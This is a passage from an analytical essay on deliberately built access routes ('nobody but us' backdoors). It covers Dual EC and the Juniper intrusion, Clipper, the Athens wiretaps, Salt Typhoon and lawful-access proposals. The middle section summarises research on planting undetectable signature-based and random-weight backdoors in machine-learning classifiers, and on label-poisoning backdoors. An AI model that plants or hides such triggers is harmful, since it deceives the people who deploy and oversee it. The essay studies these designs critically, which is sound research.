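In *Further Reflections on NOBUS*, Lin (2015) replied to critics who had sent him examples of NOBUS schemes that went wrong. He said the examples showed only that those particular schemes were flawed. For him the technical question is how long exclusive access lasts. He conceded that implanting a weakness makes a system less secure, but he expected its designers to protect it, so that outsiders would find it harder to exploit than an ordinary bug. He wrote that nobody had produced evidence of outsiders taking over an implanted weakness. When he wrote this in March 2015, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, had unknowingly been shipping products that contained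 something very close to such evidence for two and a half years.

### A generator with a secret behind it

Encryption needs random numbers, mostly to make keys. Computers usually get them from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a small secret number, called the state, into a long stream that looks random. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later number in the stream, and so any keys made from those numbers.

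Dual EC, short for dual elliptic curve, is a generator that the NSA designed and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as a standard in 2006. In cryptography, an elliptic curve gives a finite set of points and a rule for adding two points to get another. Multiplying a point by a whole number s means adding it to itself s times. A computer can do this quickly even when s is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from the starting point and the result. Recovering s is called the discrete logarithm problem, and much of the encryption on the internet depends on its difficulty.

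The generator has two public points, P and Q. From the current state s, it does two things:

1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the resulting point.
2. It multiplies P by s and keeps the horizontal coordinate of that point as the next state.

An observer who sees the output should learn nothing about the next state. But anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can multiply the output point sQ by d to get sP, the point that contains the next state, because d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP. They can then run the generator forward and predict the rest of its output. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007.

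The generator omits two bytes of the coordinate from its output, so the holder of d has to try 65,536 possibilities for them. A computer can do this very quickly, and a few bytes of the following output are usually enough to identify the right one.

A toy version uses powers in place of multiples of points, and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Let Q = 5 and d = 3, so that P is the remainder of 5³ = 125, which is 10. If the state is 18, the generator outputs the remainder of 5¹⁸, which is 6. The next state is the remainder of 10¹⁸, which is 9. An observer who knows d can compute that state from the output alone, because 6³ = 216 also leaves 9.

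Now suppose an intruder replaces Q with 20 and keeps P the same. The intruder chose 20 because 20⁵ leaves a remainder of 10, so the new secret is d = 5.

| | Original Q = 5 | Intruder's Q = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Output from state 18 | 6 | 2 |
| True next state | 9 | 9 |
| Old owner's calculation, output³ | 9 | 8 |
| Intruder's calculation, output⁵ | 2 | 9 |

The old owner now gets 8 and predicts the wrong stream. In the toy example, an outsider could find either secret by trying every power. The real curve has about 2²⁵⁶ points, too many to try, and no one has publicly shown how to find the secret from P and Q alone.

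Whoever chooses the points can arrange to know d, and a point chosen that way looks exactly like a random one. The only way to allay suspicion is to derive Q by a public recipe that leaves no opportunity to plant a secret. Buchanan treats it as settled that the NSA planted one in the standard, and cites a report that the agency secretly paid the security company RSA $10 million to use the generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) are slightly more careful in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, writing that the New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied in 2013 that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of the generator.

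### Juniper's changed lock

Juniper had been using Dual EC since October 2008 in ScreenOS, the software of its NetScreen VPN devices. After the 2013 reports, it told customers not to worry because it had generated its own Q instead of using the standard's, and it used Dual EC's output only to feed a second, conventional generator. The second safeguard would have been enough by itself, because an attacker needs to see Dual EC's raw output.

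But the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues reverse-engineered the software and found the cause, which they describe in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. The program was supposed to run the second generator in a loop until a counter passed 31. The routine that called Dual EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop never ran, and the program took its random numbers from memory that still held the raw Dual EC bytes. Several experienced researchers failed to spot the bug even though they knew the routine probably had one.

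An eavesdropper then needed to see the raw bytes. When two devices set up a VPN connection, each sends the other a *nonce*, a single-use random number, which is unencrypted in most configurations. ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, which were too short because recovering the state takes at least 26 bytes. Version 6.2, which introduced Dual EC, lengthened them to 32 bytes.

The same release began generating nonces in advance, usually before the secret numbers for the key exchange. The order matters because someone who holds d can run the generator forward but not back. An eavesdropper with d could recover the generator's state from the nonce in a recorded connection, run the generator forward to the device's secret number, and compute the key that protected the traffic.

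All of this was in place before any known intruder arrived. Some time before the releases of August and September 2012, somebody got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. They also changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test so that the test would still pass. Juniper distributed the altered software in official releases until December 2015, when it announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code.

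What the intruder could read depended on the customer's settings. Connections were exposed if they used IKEv2, the newer version of the key-exchange protocol, or the older IKEv1 with digital signatures. If IKEv1 used a shared password, the intruder also had to guess it, which was often easy. A rarer IKEv1 setting stopped the attack by encrypting the nonces. Juniper said there was no way to detect whether anyone had exploited the weakness, so outsiders don't know how much traffic the intruder read.

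The researchers knew the altered Q and had the complete software, but they couldn't compute the intruder's d. To demonstrate the attack, they bought a NetScreen device and installed their own Q, for which they knew d. They then decrypted test connections in three configurations, using only the recorded traffic of each connection. So the lock kept out a team of specialists who knew exactly where it was. It also kept out anyone who might have held the original d.

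The second piece of unauthorised code had no such lock. It was a fixed password that gave administrator access to anyone who used it to log in remotely. Somebody had added it before an April 2013 release. Researchers quickly identified it once they compared the altered software with the repaired version. Checkoway and colleagues describe the two changes as apparently unrelated.

The altered Q let the intruder read recorded traffic without connecting to the device. Checkoway and colleagues argue that building this ability from scratch would have taken a series of invasive changes, with a greater risk of discovery. With Juniper's design, the intruder only had to replace a few constants, and the output looked just as random as before. A defender of NOBUS could reply that the real failure was Juniper's security, since an intruder who can rewrite the source code can add a backdoor to any product.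 The fixed password supports this, because it needed no existing route and went unnoticed for more than two and a half years, but using it required connecting to the device. I think Checkoway and colleagues have the better argument, although it shows only that the existing design made the intrusion more useful and harder to notice.

Lin's claim therefore holds in a narrow form, since nobody is known to have picked the lock. But he asked how long exclusive access lasts, and replacing the lock also ends it.

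The 2018 account doesn't identify the intruders. Checkoway and colleagues couldn't establish how Juniper generated its original Q, or whether anyone knew the matching d. It is also unclear why Juniper chose Dual EC, which took roughly 125 times as long as the conventional generator in the researchers' test. They call the result "in effect" an exceptional access system, whatever Juniper intended. Juniper's first repair restored the original Q, and the company committed to removing Dual EC only after press coverage of the research.

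### Clipper and the evasive user

The Clipper chip failed in the opposite way, by letting users shut out the route's owner, the US government. The government announced the chip in 1993 as a way to give the public strong encryption that police could still decrypt with a warrant. AT&T built it into a telephone security device.

*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the chip worked. Each chip had its own unit key, and two escrow agencies each held half of the information needed to reconstruct it. At the start of a conversation, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. It contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that conversation encrypted under the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other data to reveal errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block under another key common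 to all the devices. Police with a wiretap would decrypt the block, read the serial number, obtain both halves of the unit key from the agencies and recover the conversation key.

To stop people leaving out the LEAF, the receiving chip wouldn't decrypt anything until it had received a valid one. But the chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the LEAF's checksum, not whether the encrypted conversation key inside was genuine.

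Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, experimented with a related device that the NSA had given him. He found that because the checksum had only 16 bits, a random block would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. A user could keep submitting random blocks to his own chip until it accepted one, then send that block with the message. The other party's chip would accept it and the strong cipher would work normally, but the police would recover nonsense.

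NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that users could defeat the feature if they took enough time and trouble. NIST also quoted Blaze's own draft, in which he wrote that 28 minutes was far too long for setting up a telephone call. That objection is fair for telephones but much weaker for stored files or email, where the sender can prepare the block in advance. A longer checksum would have helped, since a search against 32 bits at the same speed would take about three and a half years.

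However, it wouldn't have stopped users who cooperated with each other. *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (smb, 1994), a summary posted with Blaze's permission, distinguishes a rogue device that can fool an ordinary one from a pair of rogue devices that can communicate only with each other. The pair is technically less interesting, but it is all that two criminals need. They could also encrypt their words with another program before the chip received them. Frankel and Yung found further attacks on Clipper and several rival designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

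None of this let a stranger listen to anyone's calls. Juniper's case is a reason to expect more harm from a locked route, and Clipper's is a reason to expect less benefit. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum, partly because it required expensive hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Juniper and Clipper each had their own mistakes, so a defender of locked routes can reasonably ask what a competent builder could achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a strong answer for classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant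 digits, without the bank noticing.

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking the signatures. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of every application as a message and another part as a possible signature for it. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the classifier behaves normally. If an application does contain one, the added code overrides the classifier and gives whatever answer the company wants.

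Someone who can only submit applications and see the answers can't tell this classifier from an honest one. Even someone who reads all of its code can't find a single input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing other people's successful applications doesn't help either, since a signature on one message is useless for another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property *non-replicability*, and it is very nearly a mathematical definition of NOBUS. But a reader of the code may well notice the signature check and ask why a loan program contains one.

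The second construction also hides the backdoor from people who can read the code. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers, which it chooses to contain a secret pattern. Even if the bank inspects the finished network, the data and the random numbers, it has no efficient way to detect the tampering.

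The second construction is invisible, but the company triggers it by adding the same secret key to every input. An observer who sees one altered application beside the original can subtract one from the other to find the key, then use the backdoor freely. The first construction keeps out strangers but may be visible. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both invisible and exclusive to its owner.

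These proofs rest on assumptions. The signature construction needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The hidden pattern needs certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) to be hard. Nobody has proved either assumption, though most cryptographers accept them and much ordinary encryption would fail without them. The proofs also apply to observers with realistic computing power, and they assume the builder controls the training or at least its random numbers. A bank that supplied the random numbers itself would block the second construction.

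An undetectable backdoor can still be removed. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a user can average the classifier's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input, which cancels the effect of a small enough trigger even if no one finds it. This works only if the user knows roughly how large the trigger can be, and heavy averaging makes the classifier less accurate.

The builder also needs the right kind of access to the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker chooses labels that follow a secret rule about which inputs are triggers, and the model learns the rule in training. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard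 for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko's result comes from a preprint and assumes that the defender has enough representative examples of triggers, which may be very hard to get. The result is consistent with the 2022 constructions, because those insert the secret through the code or the random numbers. It suggests that a proper lock requires a builder with deep access to the system, like the access Jia Tan had to xz.

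### Theft, replacement and coercion

The theorems protect only against people who don't have the key, so the owner still has to keep it safe. A thief with a copy can do everything the owner can. Keys are small and easy to copy, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The NSA failed to keep its hacking tools from the Shadow Brokers, which is a reason to doubt that any agency can guard a key indefinitely. The risk is greater for a key that officials need every week than for one a spy uses twice. Blaze counted the growing database of users' keys among Clipper's basic problems for the same reason.

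The key can be replaced in the signature construction, as it was at Juniper. The classifier contains the public key for checking signatures, which plays the same role as Q in ScreenOS, and anyone who can alter the file can substitute their own. Manufacturers often sign their software so that devices will reject altered copies. This protects against tampering with an update on its way to the customer, but Juniper's intruder changed the source code, and Juniper then distributed the altered software as its own.

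A signature that an owner makes under threat or a court order is identical to one made willingly, so the lock can't prevent coerced use. Splitting the key between two agencies, as Clipper did, means that bribing a clerk in one of them isn't enough to obtain the whole key, but it protects less against a government that can give orders to both.

Even if outsiders had no chance of working out the key, a locked route would still be exposed to theft, replacement and coercion. Suppose that each has a 1% chance of happening in any year, independently of the others. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The 1% is invented, and a careful owner might do much better. But better cryptography would not lower the 26%, because none of these three risks involves breaking the cryptography.

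## Access built for the authorities

Clipper had too few users to show how a lawful access route holds up in everyday use. Telephone wiretapping is a better test. Many countries openly require phone companies to build it into their networks. In the US, the requirement comes from the 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA).

### The wiretap that Vodafone hadn't bought

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, somebody installed extra software in three telephone exchanges belonging to Vodafone Greece. Over the next seven months, the software tapped about 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, several peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs how it worked from technical documents and testimony to the Greek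 parliament.

Ericsson's exchanges used two programs for lawful wiretaps. One ran inside the exchange and copied the sound of a call to a line used by the police. The other gave the phone company's staff a form for entering the details of each warrant. Each program kept a list of taps, which an auditor could compare. A tap on the exchange's list that was missing from the other list was probably illegal.

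Vodafone hadn't bought the wiretapping option, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 installed the program for copying calls in its exchanges anyway. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal account that a phone company had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords that activated the feature. Vodafone therefore had the copying program but not the one that recorded who had requested the copies.

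Ericsson had designed its exchanges to run for decades without a restart, so engineers could alter the software while it was running. They replaced an instruction with a jump to spare memory that held new code. The intruders used the same method on 29 of the exchange's roughly 1,760 blocks of code. Their software switched on the copying program directly and sent the copied calls to 14 mobile phones.

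The software also hid itself by keeping the list of tapped numbers in its own part of the memory and leaving its activity out of the list of running programs. If an administrator typed a harmless command followed by six spaces, the exchange stopped keeping its log, turned off the alarm that should have reported this, and accepted wiretap commands.

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped some text messages from being delivered. Ericsson investigated the failures and found the tapped numbers in a stored copy of the exchange's memory. Vodafone removed the intruders' software on 8 March, before the police could trace the 14 phones, and later lost access logs and visitor records that might have identified the intruders. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA officer who had worked at the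 US embassy, but no trial has established who was responsible.

An ordinary break-in at a phone company might yield billing records, which show who called whom. To listen, an intruder has to copy live calls without disrupting them. Mobile calls were encrypted only between the phone and the nearest base station, so they passed through the exchange unencrypted. Ericsson had already written and tested a program to copy them there. Intruders this skilled could perhaps have written their own, but they would have had to add more foreign code to a running exchange, and a fault in the code they did add led to their discovery.

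The missing program would have made an audit possible, so a defender of lawful wiretapping has some grounds to say that the real mistake was installing half of a system. But the intruders also kept their numbers out of the exchange's official list, so comparing that list with the program's might have revealed nothing. Spinellis reports that Matt Blaze saw the affair as evidence that built-in wiretap functions are inviting targets, and that the computer scientist Steven Bellovin agreed but also stressed logs and procedures.

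The affair supports the premise that a built-in route is powerful and present in every copy of a product. The function came with the upgrade, so other phone companies that hadn't asked for it presumably had it too.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers that the US government links to Chinese intelligence. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the group had broken into several US carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached the systems the carriers use to comply with wiretap orders. The following month, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed in a joint statement that hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that US authorities had requested under court orders.

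In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published a longer technical account. They traced the activity back to at least 2021 and found that the hackers had mostly used publicly known flaws in network equipment. The agencies hadn't seen the group use any zero-days. The FBI said at the time that the campaign had reached at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries.

So the hackers don't seem to have got in through the wiretap systems. Once inside a carrier, they could probably have taken call records without using those systems. But the court-ordered requests could add information about whom the US authorities were watching. A spy agency that learns one of its agents is under surveillance can warn the agent, or use the tapped line to feed false information to whoever is listening.

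*Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann et al., 2015) mentions an earlier case in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and looked through its database of surveillance targets, presumably for the same reason. In both cases, some of the harm fell on the authorities the access was built for.

Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence than Athens of what built-in access lets intruders do. The joint statement doesn't establish whether the hackers started any wiretaps of their own through the lawful systems, or how many surveillance targets they identified. The case does show that a law requiring access doesn't guarantee that companies protect it. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US carriers, ruled that CALEA also required them to secure their networks against intruders. It reversed that ruling in November.

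US officials also responded by recommending *end-to-end encryption*, in which only the devices at the two ends of a conversation hold the keys, so the company carrying the messages can't read them. In December 2024 CISA advised people at high risk of being targeted, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging apps, which are the apps police forces most often complain about.

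### The case in *Keys Under Doormats*

The best-known argument against exceptional access is the 2015 report *Keys Under Doormats*, written by a group led by the computer scientist Hal Abelson. Neumann's column makes the same argument more briefly. Several members of the group, including Blaze, had opposed Clipper in the 1990s. The group objects to what engineers would have to build, not to lawful surveillance in principle.

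They first point out that exceptional access would undo *forward secrecy*. Two devices that use forward secrecy agree on a temporary key and delete it right after use. Someone who breaks into a server in June can't read the messages it carried in May, even if they recorded the encrypted traffic at the time, because the keys no longer exist. For the police to read May's messages in June, somebody has to keep the keys, or copies of them encrypted with a master key.

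A careful operator could reduce the damage by changing the master key every month and destroying each one after a year. A thief who stole all the stored keys could then read 12 months of messages instead of every message ever sent, but with forward secrecy the thief could read none of them. This objection is weaker for access that begins only when a judge signs a warrant, as with a traditional wiretap, because such access doesn't require anyone to keep old keys.

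Their second objection is complexity. Each new feature can interact with existing ones in ways nobody planned, and a requirement covering all messaging and storage would involve hundreds of thousands of developers. Police would normally use the feature in secret, which makes it harder to test. This risk is hard to quantify, but Athens is a good example. Engineers could alter a running exchange, for sensible reasons, and the intruders used that ability to operate a dormant wiretap program that did nothing by itself.

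The third objection is that exceptional access creates concentrated targets. Anyone who gets the authorities' keys can read everything the authorities can. Engineers usually protect such keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several people, but Neumann and his co-authors argue that the police want access too quickly for that. They compare the danger to the break-in at the US Office of Personnel Management, in which many agencies lost sensitive data because they all relied on one poorly secured institution.

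"Keys Under Doormats" argues that the greatest obstacle to building in access for the authorities may be jurisdiction. A British company that makes an app people use in China might have to give the Chinese police access as well, and cryptography offers no way to determine which governments deserve it.

None of this proves that safe access is impossible. The column concludes that legislators should reject exceptional access unless it comes with a concrete technical proposal and adequate answers to the legal questions. That was a reasonable demand in 2015, when officials mostly described what they wanted and left the design to others. Several people have since proposed designs, and the objections don't apply equally to all of them.

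### An extra participant

In 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, suggested that a messaging company could silently add the police to a conversation as an extra participant.

In an end-to-end encrypted group chat, each phone encrypts what it sends so that every member's device can read it. The phone needs the members' public keys, which it usually gets from a directory run by the company. Under a warrant, the company would add a police device's key to the keys the directory returns and stop the app from notifying members that somebody had joined. The users' phones would then encrypt their messages for the police as well as for the group's members.

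The proposal avoids some of the problems that *Keys Under Doormats* described. There is no master key to steal, the cipher stays as strong as before, and forward secrecy still protects old messages. The company has to act separately for each target, which makes mass surveillance harder. Levy and Robinson compared the result to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone wires. They could also point out that users already trusted the company, which runs the directory, not to add strangers.

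In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, opposed the idea in an open letter, mainly because apps would have to mislead their users about who was in a conversation. A company normally ships the same app to everybody, so hiding a police device from one suspect would mean putting the hiding function on every phone. An intruder who took control of the directory would then find a way to listen unnoticed already installed, much as the intruders in Athens did.

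Apple and WhatsApp have since introduced ways to check that the directory lists the same keys for a person no matter who looks them up. These checks can expose an extra device, whoever added it. A company that adopted the British proposal would have to weaken the checks or make an exception for the police. The proposal is safer than a master key, but it would therefore prevent users from detecting a corrupt employee or a foreign hacker who added a device.

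### Keys that companies already guard

Another reply is that technology companies already guard extremely powerful keys, so they should be able to guard one more. An iPhone installs new system software only if Apple has signed it with a secret key. In 2016 the FBI wanted to get into the phone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes how the government asked a court to make Apple write and sign a version of the software without the feature that erased the phone after too many wrong passcodes. Apple fought the order in court.

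In 2018, Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed a way for police to unlock phones they had seized. Each phone would store its own passcode, encrypted so that only the manufacturer could read it. Police with a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would decrypt it in a secure vault. Unlocking the phone would also freeze it permanently, so that nobody could alter the evidence or secretly return the phone to its owner. A remote hacker couldn't use the system without getting hold of the phone.

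This is a serious objection to the claim that companies can't keep important keys safe. But a company uses its software-signing key only occasionally, whereas it might have to use a key to decrypt passcodes for police forces every day. Suppose each use of a key has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to its loss. A key used 12 times a year would have about a 0.01% chance of being lost that year, while a key used 50,000 times would have a chance of 1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

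The consequences of theft also differ. A thief with the signing key still has to get false software onto somebody's phone, where an expert may later find it. A thief with a decryption key can read copied data in private, and replacing the key doesn't protect data already copied. Ozzie's requirement that police have the phone in hand considerably reduces the danger from a stolen decryption key.

His design had another problem, which the cryptographer Eran Tromer pointed out. A criminal could rig a phone to display the encrypted passcode of a different phone. Police who requested access to the rigged phone would then receive the passcode for the other one. A better design might fix this, but the mistake illustrates the complexity that *Keys Under Doormats* warned about.

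### Cryptography that enforces the warrant

Some cryptographers have tried to build the legal limits on surveillance into the encryption itself. In 2018, Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed encryption that a government could break, but only at a high cost per message. They discussed costs between about $1,000 and $1 million. Their system would make part of each message's key weak enough to find by trying possibilities.

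If breaking each message cost $1,000, a government could afford to read a murder suspect's last ten messages, but reading a million would cost $1 billion. Nobody has to store any keys. However, as with Hayden's supercomputers, rivals can also pay to break messages, and the price falls over time. If the cost halved every two and a half years, someone could record a message that costs $1,000 to break today and break it in ten years for about $60.

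In a 2021 paper, Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer looked for a way to make secret misuse of police access to encrypted messages impossible. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*. In their system, the police can decrypt messages only after a record of the warrant has appeared on a public ledger that nobody can secretly edit. The record needn't name the suspect, but it lets the public see how often the police use the power. Someone who stole the police's keys would also have to leave a record to decrypt messages.

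According to the paper, existing cryptographic tools are enough to build the system if it only has to give access to messages sent after the warrant. Access to earlier messages appears to require extractable witness encryption, a much more exotic tool that nobody knows how to build in practical form. Investigators often want these earlier messages because they usually start investigating after the crime.

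These protocols make theft harder to hide and mass surveillance more expensive. They don't prevent a government from openly authorising bad surveillance, because if a court routinely approved warrants against journalists, those warrants would still be valid.

### Crimes left unsolved

Anyone who counts only the risks of access will always favour refusing it. Preneel (2026), in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, sums up the police argument: law enforcement exists to protect society, it has always been able to get information with a warrant, and new technology shouldn't change that. Investigators can add that lack of access does harm every week, when a murder goes unsolved or a child stays with an abuser because nobody could read the messages that would have provided the evidence, while the theft of a master key is only something that might happen.

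The value of access depends on how many more crimes it would let the police solve. If access created a 2% chance each year of a disaster as harmful as 5,000 unsolved serious crimes, it would have to solve more than 100 additional serious crimes a year to be worthwhile. A country might well exceed that number, but nobody has good estimates of any of these figures.

Preneel notes that the supporting data are limited. The FBI used to say it had been unable to open about 7,800 phones in 2017, but in May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the bureau had counted many phones more than once and that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. An FBI unit had also warned in 1992, according to Neumann and his co-authors, that within three years at most 40% of its wiretaps would be intelligible, and perhaps none, but this did not happen.

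The police have also found other ways to read encrypted messages. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug gangs, and read messages as people sent them. European authorities later credited the operation with more than 6,500 arrests. Investigators then broke into two similar services, Sky ECC and Exclu. If criminals can move to specialised services like these, requiring ordinary apps to give the authorities access may mainly affect less careful offenders and ordinary users.

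Poor statistics and impressive police operations don't prove that the lost evidence is unimportant, though. Breaking into a service used by 60,000 people is a huge project and doesn't help a local detective with one locked phone. Opponents of access also lack good numbers, so they should be cautious about claiming that its benefits are small.

### Where the security argument runs out

Monteiro argues that opponents of exceptional access rely too heavily on security arguments. They present the dispute as a choice between two kinds of security, which gives even people who care little about privacy a reason to oppose backdoors. This has worked well politically. But if the new cryptographic protocols succeed in making exceptional access secure, anyone who objected to it only because it was insecure will no longer have a reason to oppose it.

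Monteiro thinks the problem exists even if those protocols never work. A legislature could offset the risk of a new access route by reducing risk elsewhere, for example by changing the interception requirements it already imposes. If total security stayed the same, an argument based only on security would give no reason to reject the trade-off.

Government hacking raises a similar problem. Several opponents of backdoors have accepted that police may break into a suspect's device through an existing flaw. This gives governments a reason to leave flaws unrepaired, which makes other people less secure. The opponents could answer that using an existing flaw adds no new one, and that hacking is expensive enough to discourage mass use. This defence is reasonable on security grounds, but it weakens the longer a government keeps a flaw secret.

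Monteiro's other example is Apple's 2021 plan for iPhones to compare photographs being uploaded to iCloud with digital fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would have reviewed the matches once an account had about 30. The company dropped the plan in 2022 after many long-standing critics of exceptional access had opposed it. They feared, among other things, that governments would order Apple to search for other material, such as political images. The people in charge of the system would be the ones misusing it, so no outsider would need to steal anything.

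Monteiro's criticism is sound, though he doesn't say what fuller idea of privacy is needed. In the expected harm P × H, P is the chance that an *outsider* learns of the route, so the formula leaves out harm done by the rightful holder. The strong conclusion that no benefit can justify a route therefore needs a further argument about what governments may do to citizens even when nobody else can get in.

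### London, Ottawa and Brussels

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, the government can order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data, and the company must not reveal that the order exists. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such an order the month before. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that end-to-end encrypts most of what a user keeps in iCloud, and reportedly covered users anywhere in the world.

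Apple stopped offering the setting in the UK instead of building a way around it. British users were left with ordinary iCloud storage, where Apple holds most of the keys and can respond to warrants. Their data is easier for both hackers and the police to reach, but they know this. If Apple had complied in secret, people would have kept trusting a protection that no longer worked, and the access route would have been hidden even though a public law authorised it.

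The order also raised the question of jurisdiction that *Keys Under Doormats* discussed. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that the UK had agreed to drop its demand because it would have given access to Americans' data. That October, the Financial Times reported that the UK had issued a new order covering only British users. The narrower order may settle the diplomatic dispute, but Apple would still have to build the access route before it could limit it to British users.

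Canada's Bill C-22, as introduced in 2026, would allow ministers to order communications companies to build and maintain the ability to answer warrants. A company would not have to comply if doing so would introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into its products. Australia adopted a similar exception in 2018. The scope of the exception depends on what "systemic" means. If a hidden way of reading messages always counts as a systemic vulnerability, the exception cancels most of the ministers' power. If it counts only when someone uses it against everybody, the British idea of adding a silent participant would probably be allowed, even though every phone would carry the function that hides the police.

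A 2022 proposal from the European Commission would have let authorities require messaging services to search messages for child sexual abuse material. A company can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so the search has to happen on the user's phone before the app encrypts them. In an open letter, 629 experts objected that scanning on the phone defeats the purpose of end-to-end encryption and that no scanner is accurate enough for the job.

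The accuracy problem comes mostly from scale. Suppose people send a billion pictures a day, 1,000 of them illegal, and a scanner catches 90% of the illegal ones while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 900 illegal pictures and about a million innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand will be correct. Scanners that look only for copies of known images make far fewer mistakes than those that try to recognise new ones, so the objection is much stronger against scanning for new images. In November 2025 the EU's member governments agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning and let companies continue to scan voluntarily.

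### If the bugs run out

Green suggested in August 2026 that these disputes may soon get worse. He starts from what SC Media's *Cryptography expert* calls an "uneasy truce", in which governments bought hacking tools and spyware and put less pressure on companies to build backdoors. The San Bernardino case ended this way when the FBI withdrew its demand after a third party helped it get into the phone, so the courts never had to decide whether Apple could be forced to help.

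Green thinks AI may end the truce by making software too secure. If companies use AI to find and repair flaws on a large scale, major programs could run out of remotely exploitable bugs within about two years. Police and intelligence agencies would lose much of their access and go back to legislators to demand backdoors. He thinks this would be a terrible outcome, because countries would deliberately weaken their own systems just as they had learned to defend them.

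AI is finding bugs in other software besides PHP. *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that researchers and partners found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects within six weeks of the launch of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model. A ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt describes an internal Microsoft presentation that said Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in the company's SharePoint software in April 2026 alone. A manager said the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could fix them.

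So the first effect may be many unrepaired flaws, which governments can look for with the same kinds of AI tools. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also describes AI as speeding up the race between attackers and defenders.

The long-run supply of flaws depends on how quickly programmers add new ones. If they add *a* flaws each month and repair a fraction *f* of the existing ones, the number settles at *a*/*f*. With 100 new flaws a month and 5% repaired, it settles at 2,000. Suppose AI makes repair five times as fast but also helps people write so much code that they add three times as many flaws. The number then settles at 300/0.25, or 1,200, which is much lower but still far from zero. Green's prediction is more plausible for the core software of phones, which manufacturers change carefully, than for the many hastily written apps that run on it.

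Other specialists are divided over Green's argument, and the security researchers Kashfi and Moussouris are among those who have objected to it. SC Media reports that some experts expect AI to help researchers find complex flaws they can't find now, and that some think new protections built into devices will hinder government hackers more than AI will. The second objection challenges Green's explanation but not his political worry, because police who can no longer open phones will want another way in, whichever technology shut them out.

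Even if Green is right about the bugs, legislators wouldn't have to pass new backdoor laws. They could spend more on traditional investigation, or accept that some evidence is lost. But as Green's argument shows, a backdoor built for the police becomes a greater risk as software improves. While phones have many accidental flaws, a foreign spy agency has little reason to concentrate on the backdoor. If repairs remove most of those flaws, the backdoor becomes one of the few ways left to get in, and every agency that used to buy exploits will have a reason to look for it.

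## Why exploits serve attack and defence alike

The exploits that those agencies buy mostly depend on accidental flaws. Unlike a built-in route, such a flaw has no owner with a plan for it, and the same exploit can be useful to the company that made the software, to a bank testing its own defences and to a thief. This makes exploits *dual use*, a term that governments apply to goods with both peaceful and military purposes.

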